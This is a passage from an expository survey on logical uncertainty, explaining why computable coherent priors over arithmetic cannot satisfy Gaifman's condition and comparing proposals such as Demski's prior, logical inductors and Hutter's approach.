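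Abandoning non-dogmatism altogether does not help either, if the limit has to be fully coherent. Garrabrant and colleagues note that computable approximation, coherence in the limit and Gaifman's condition already conflict. Even a much weaker version of the condition fails, because no coherent P that a program can approximate gives every true Π<sub>1</sub> sentence a probability of at least 1%.

1. Joining finitely many true Π<sub>1</sub> sentences with "and" gives another one, up to equivalence. So the probability that all true Π<sub>1</sub> sentences hold together is at least 1%.
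2. By a standard theorem about conditional probability, some finite set of extra assumptions raises this figure above 90%.
3. Add all true Π<sub>1</sub> sentences to PA. Under the extra assumptions, every theorem of the resulting theory has a probability above 0.9, and every sentence it refutes has one below 0.1.
4. A computer that could also look up whether any program halts could calculate P and use it to sort the theorems from the refutable sentences. The result behind section 2's sorting argument extends to such computers and rules this out.

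The same argument works for any percentage above 0. So every logical inductor over PA assigns, in the limit, more than a 99% chance of halting to some programs that never halt. For any finite list of programs that never halt, a designer can choose an inductor that is nearly right about them, but no inductor is even roughly right about all programs that never halt.

### What each proposal gives up

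Demski's prior, the version in *Inductive Coherence* and logical inductors all fail Gaifman's condition. Demski's prior fails it because, if PA does not prove a universal claim, the sentence "there is a counterexample" remains consistent with any number of successful tests. The chance of drawing that sentence first never shrinks, so the probability of the universal claim stays below 1. Any prior that meets the workshop's third requirement has the same limitation.

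Hutter and his co-authors keep Gaifman's condition and the mild form of non-dogmatism, so they have to give up computable approximation. They argue that their theory could still guide approximations in practical reasoners, but a program that follows it can't converge to their probabilities on every sentence. Christiano's 2014 algorithm gives up exact coherence at each stage to be tractable. The theorem is about limits, so this alone does not avoid it. If the algorithm's probabilities converge to a coherent limit, that limit cannot satisfy Gaifman's condition.

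At a MIRI workshop in July 2013, Marcello Herreshoff suggested drawing only Π<sub>1</sub> sentences when building a random theory. PA refutes every false Π<sub>1</sub> sentence, so the process keeps only true ones and eventually draws them all. Every true Π<sub>1</sub> sentence therefore gets probability 1, and a program can approximate the resulting probabilities. But the random theory may neither prove nor disprove a more complicated sentence. The sentence and its negation can then both have probability 0, as in the simple proof-searching method in section 1.

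### Is there a right answer to find?

Mathematicians often call an unproved statement "probably true", and Gowers (2023) asks what this could mean. There should be a right prior if the judgement is an estimate that everyone with the same evidence ought to share, but there may not be one if it is only the odds at which someone would bet.

Simplicity does not single out one prior, because description lengths depend on the choice of language or machine, as the predicates and the three-bit example illustrate. Those who hope for a right prior usually appeal to simplicity because a prior that favours short descriptions gives every consistent sentence a nonzero probability without explicitly favouring any branch of mathematics. But even with the language fixed, simplicity is a poor guide to independent sentences, because a sentence and its negation differ by only one symbol; for example, "PA is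 inconsistent" is about as short as "PA is consistent". The impossibility results also apply to any simplicity prior that is coherent and that a program can approximate, whatever its language, so each such prior is badly wrong about some programs that never halt.

Someone who regards every coherent prior as equally rational can accept the theorem, since they never required Gaifman's condition, but they must also accept that a reasoner with a lasting probability of 0.999 for "PA is inconsistent" is no less rational than one with 0.001. Limits on computation narrow the choice somewhat. *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* proves that, on a broad class of spaces, no program can calculate a probability measure that is finitely but not countably additive, and concludes that countable additivity is the right norm for limited reasoners. If so, such reasoners cannot answer Belot's objection by giving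 up countable additivity. But the result gives no reason to prefer 0.001 to 0.999. The 2026 construction of Mercier and colleagues, which depends on how the designer orders the sentences, gives no such reason either.

Garrabrant and colleagues claim, more cautiously, that their criterion captures "a portion" of good reasoning about logic. They collected 17 desirable properties from the literature and designed their algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation by fast traders. Ten more follow from these, including learning statistical patterns, which Demski's prior seems to get wrong. The algorithm does not satisfy Gaifman's condition, is not efficient, and cannot choose which questions to work on. It is unclear how well it handles questions about impossible situations, or old evidence that supports a new theory. Further conditions could therefore rule out some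 logical inductors, even if Gaifman's cannot be one of those conditions.

Accuracy alone cannot single out one prior. Take any coherent prior P that a program can approximate and that gives no true sentence probability 0. P gives some true Π<sub>1</sub> sentence χ a probability of 1% or less. Conditioning P on χ produces another prior of the same kind, which assigns at least 100 times as much probability as P does to every true description of arithmetic that includes χ. This improvement can be repeated without end, although no program can reliably find the sentences to condition on.
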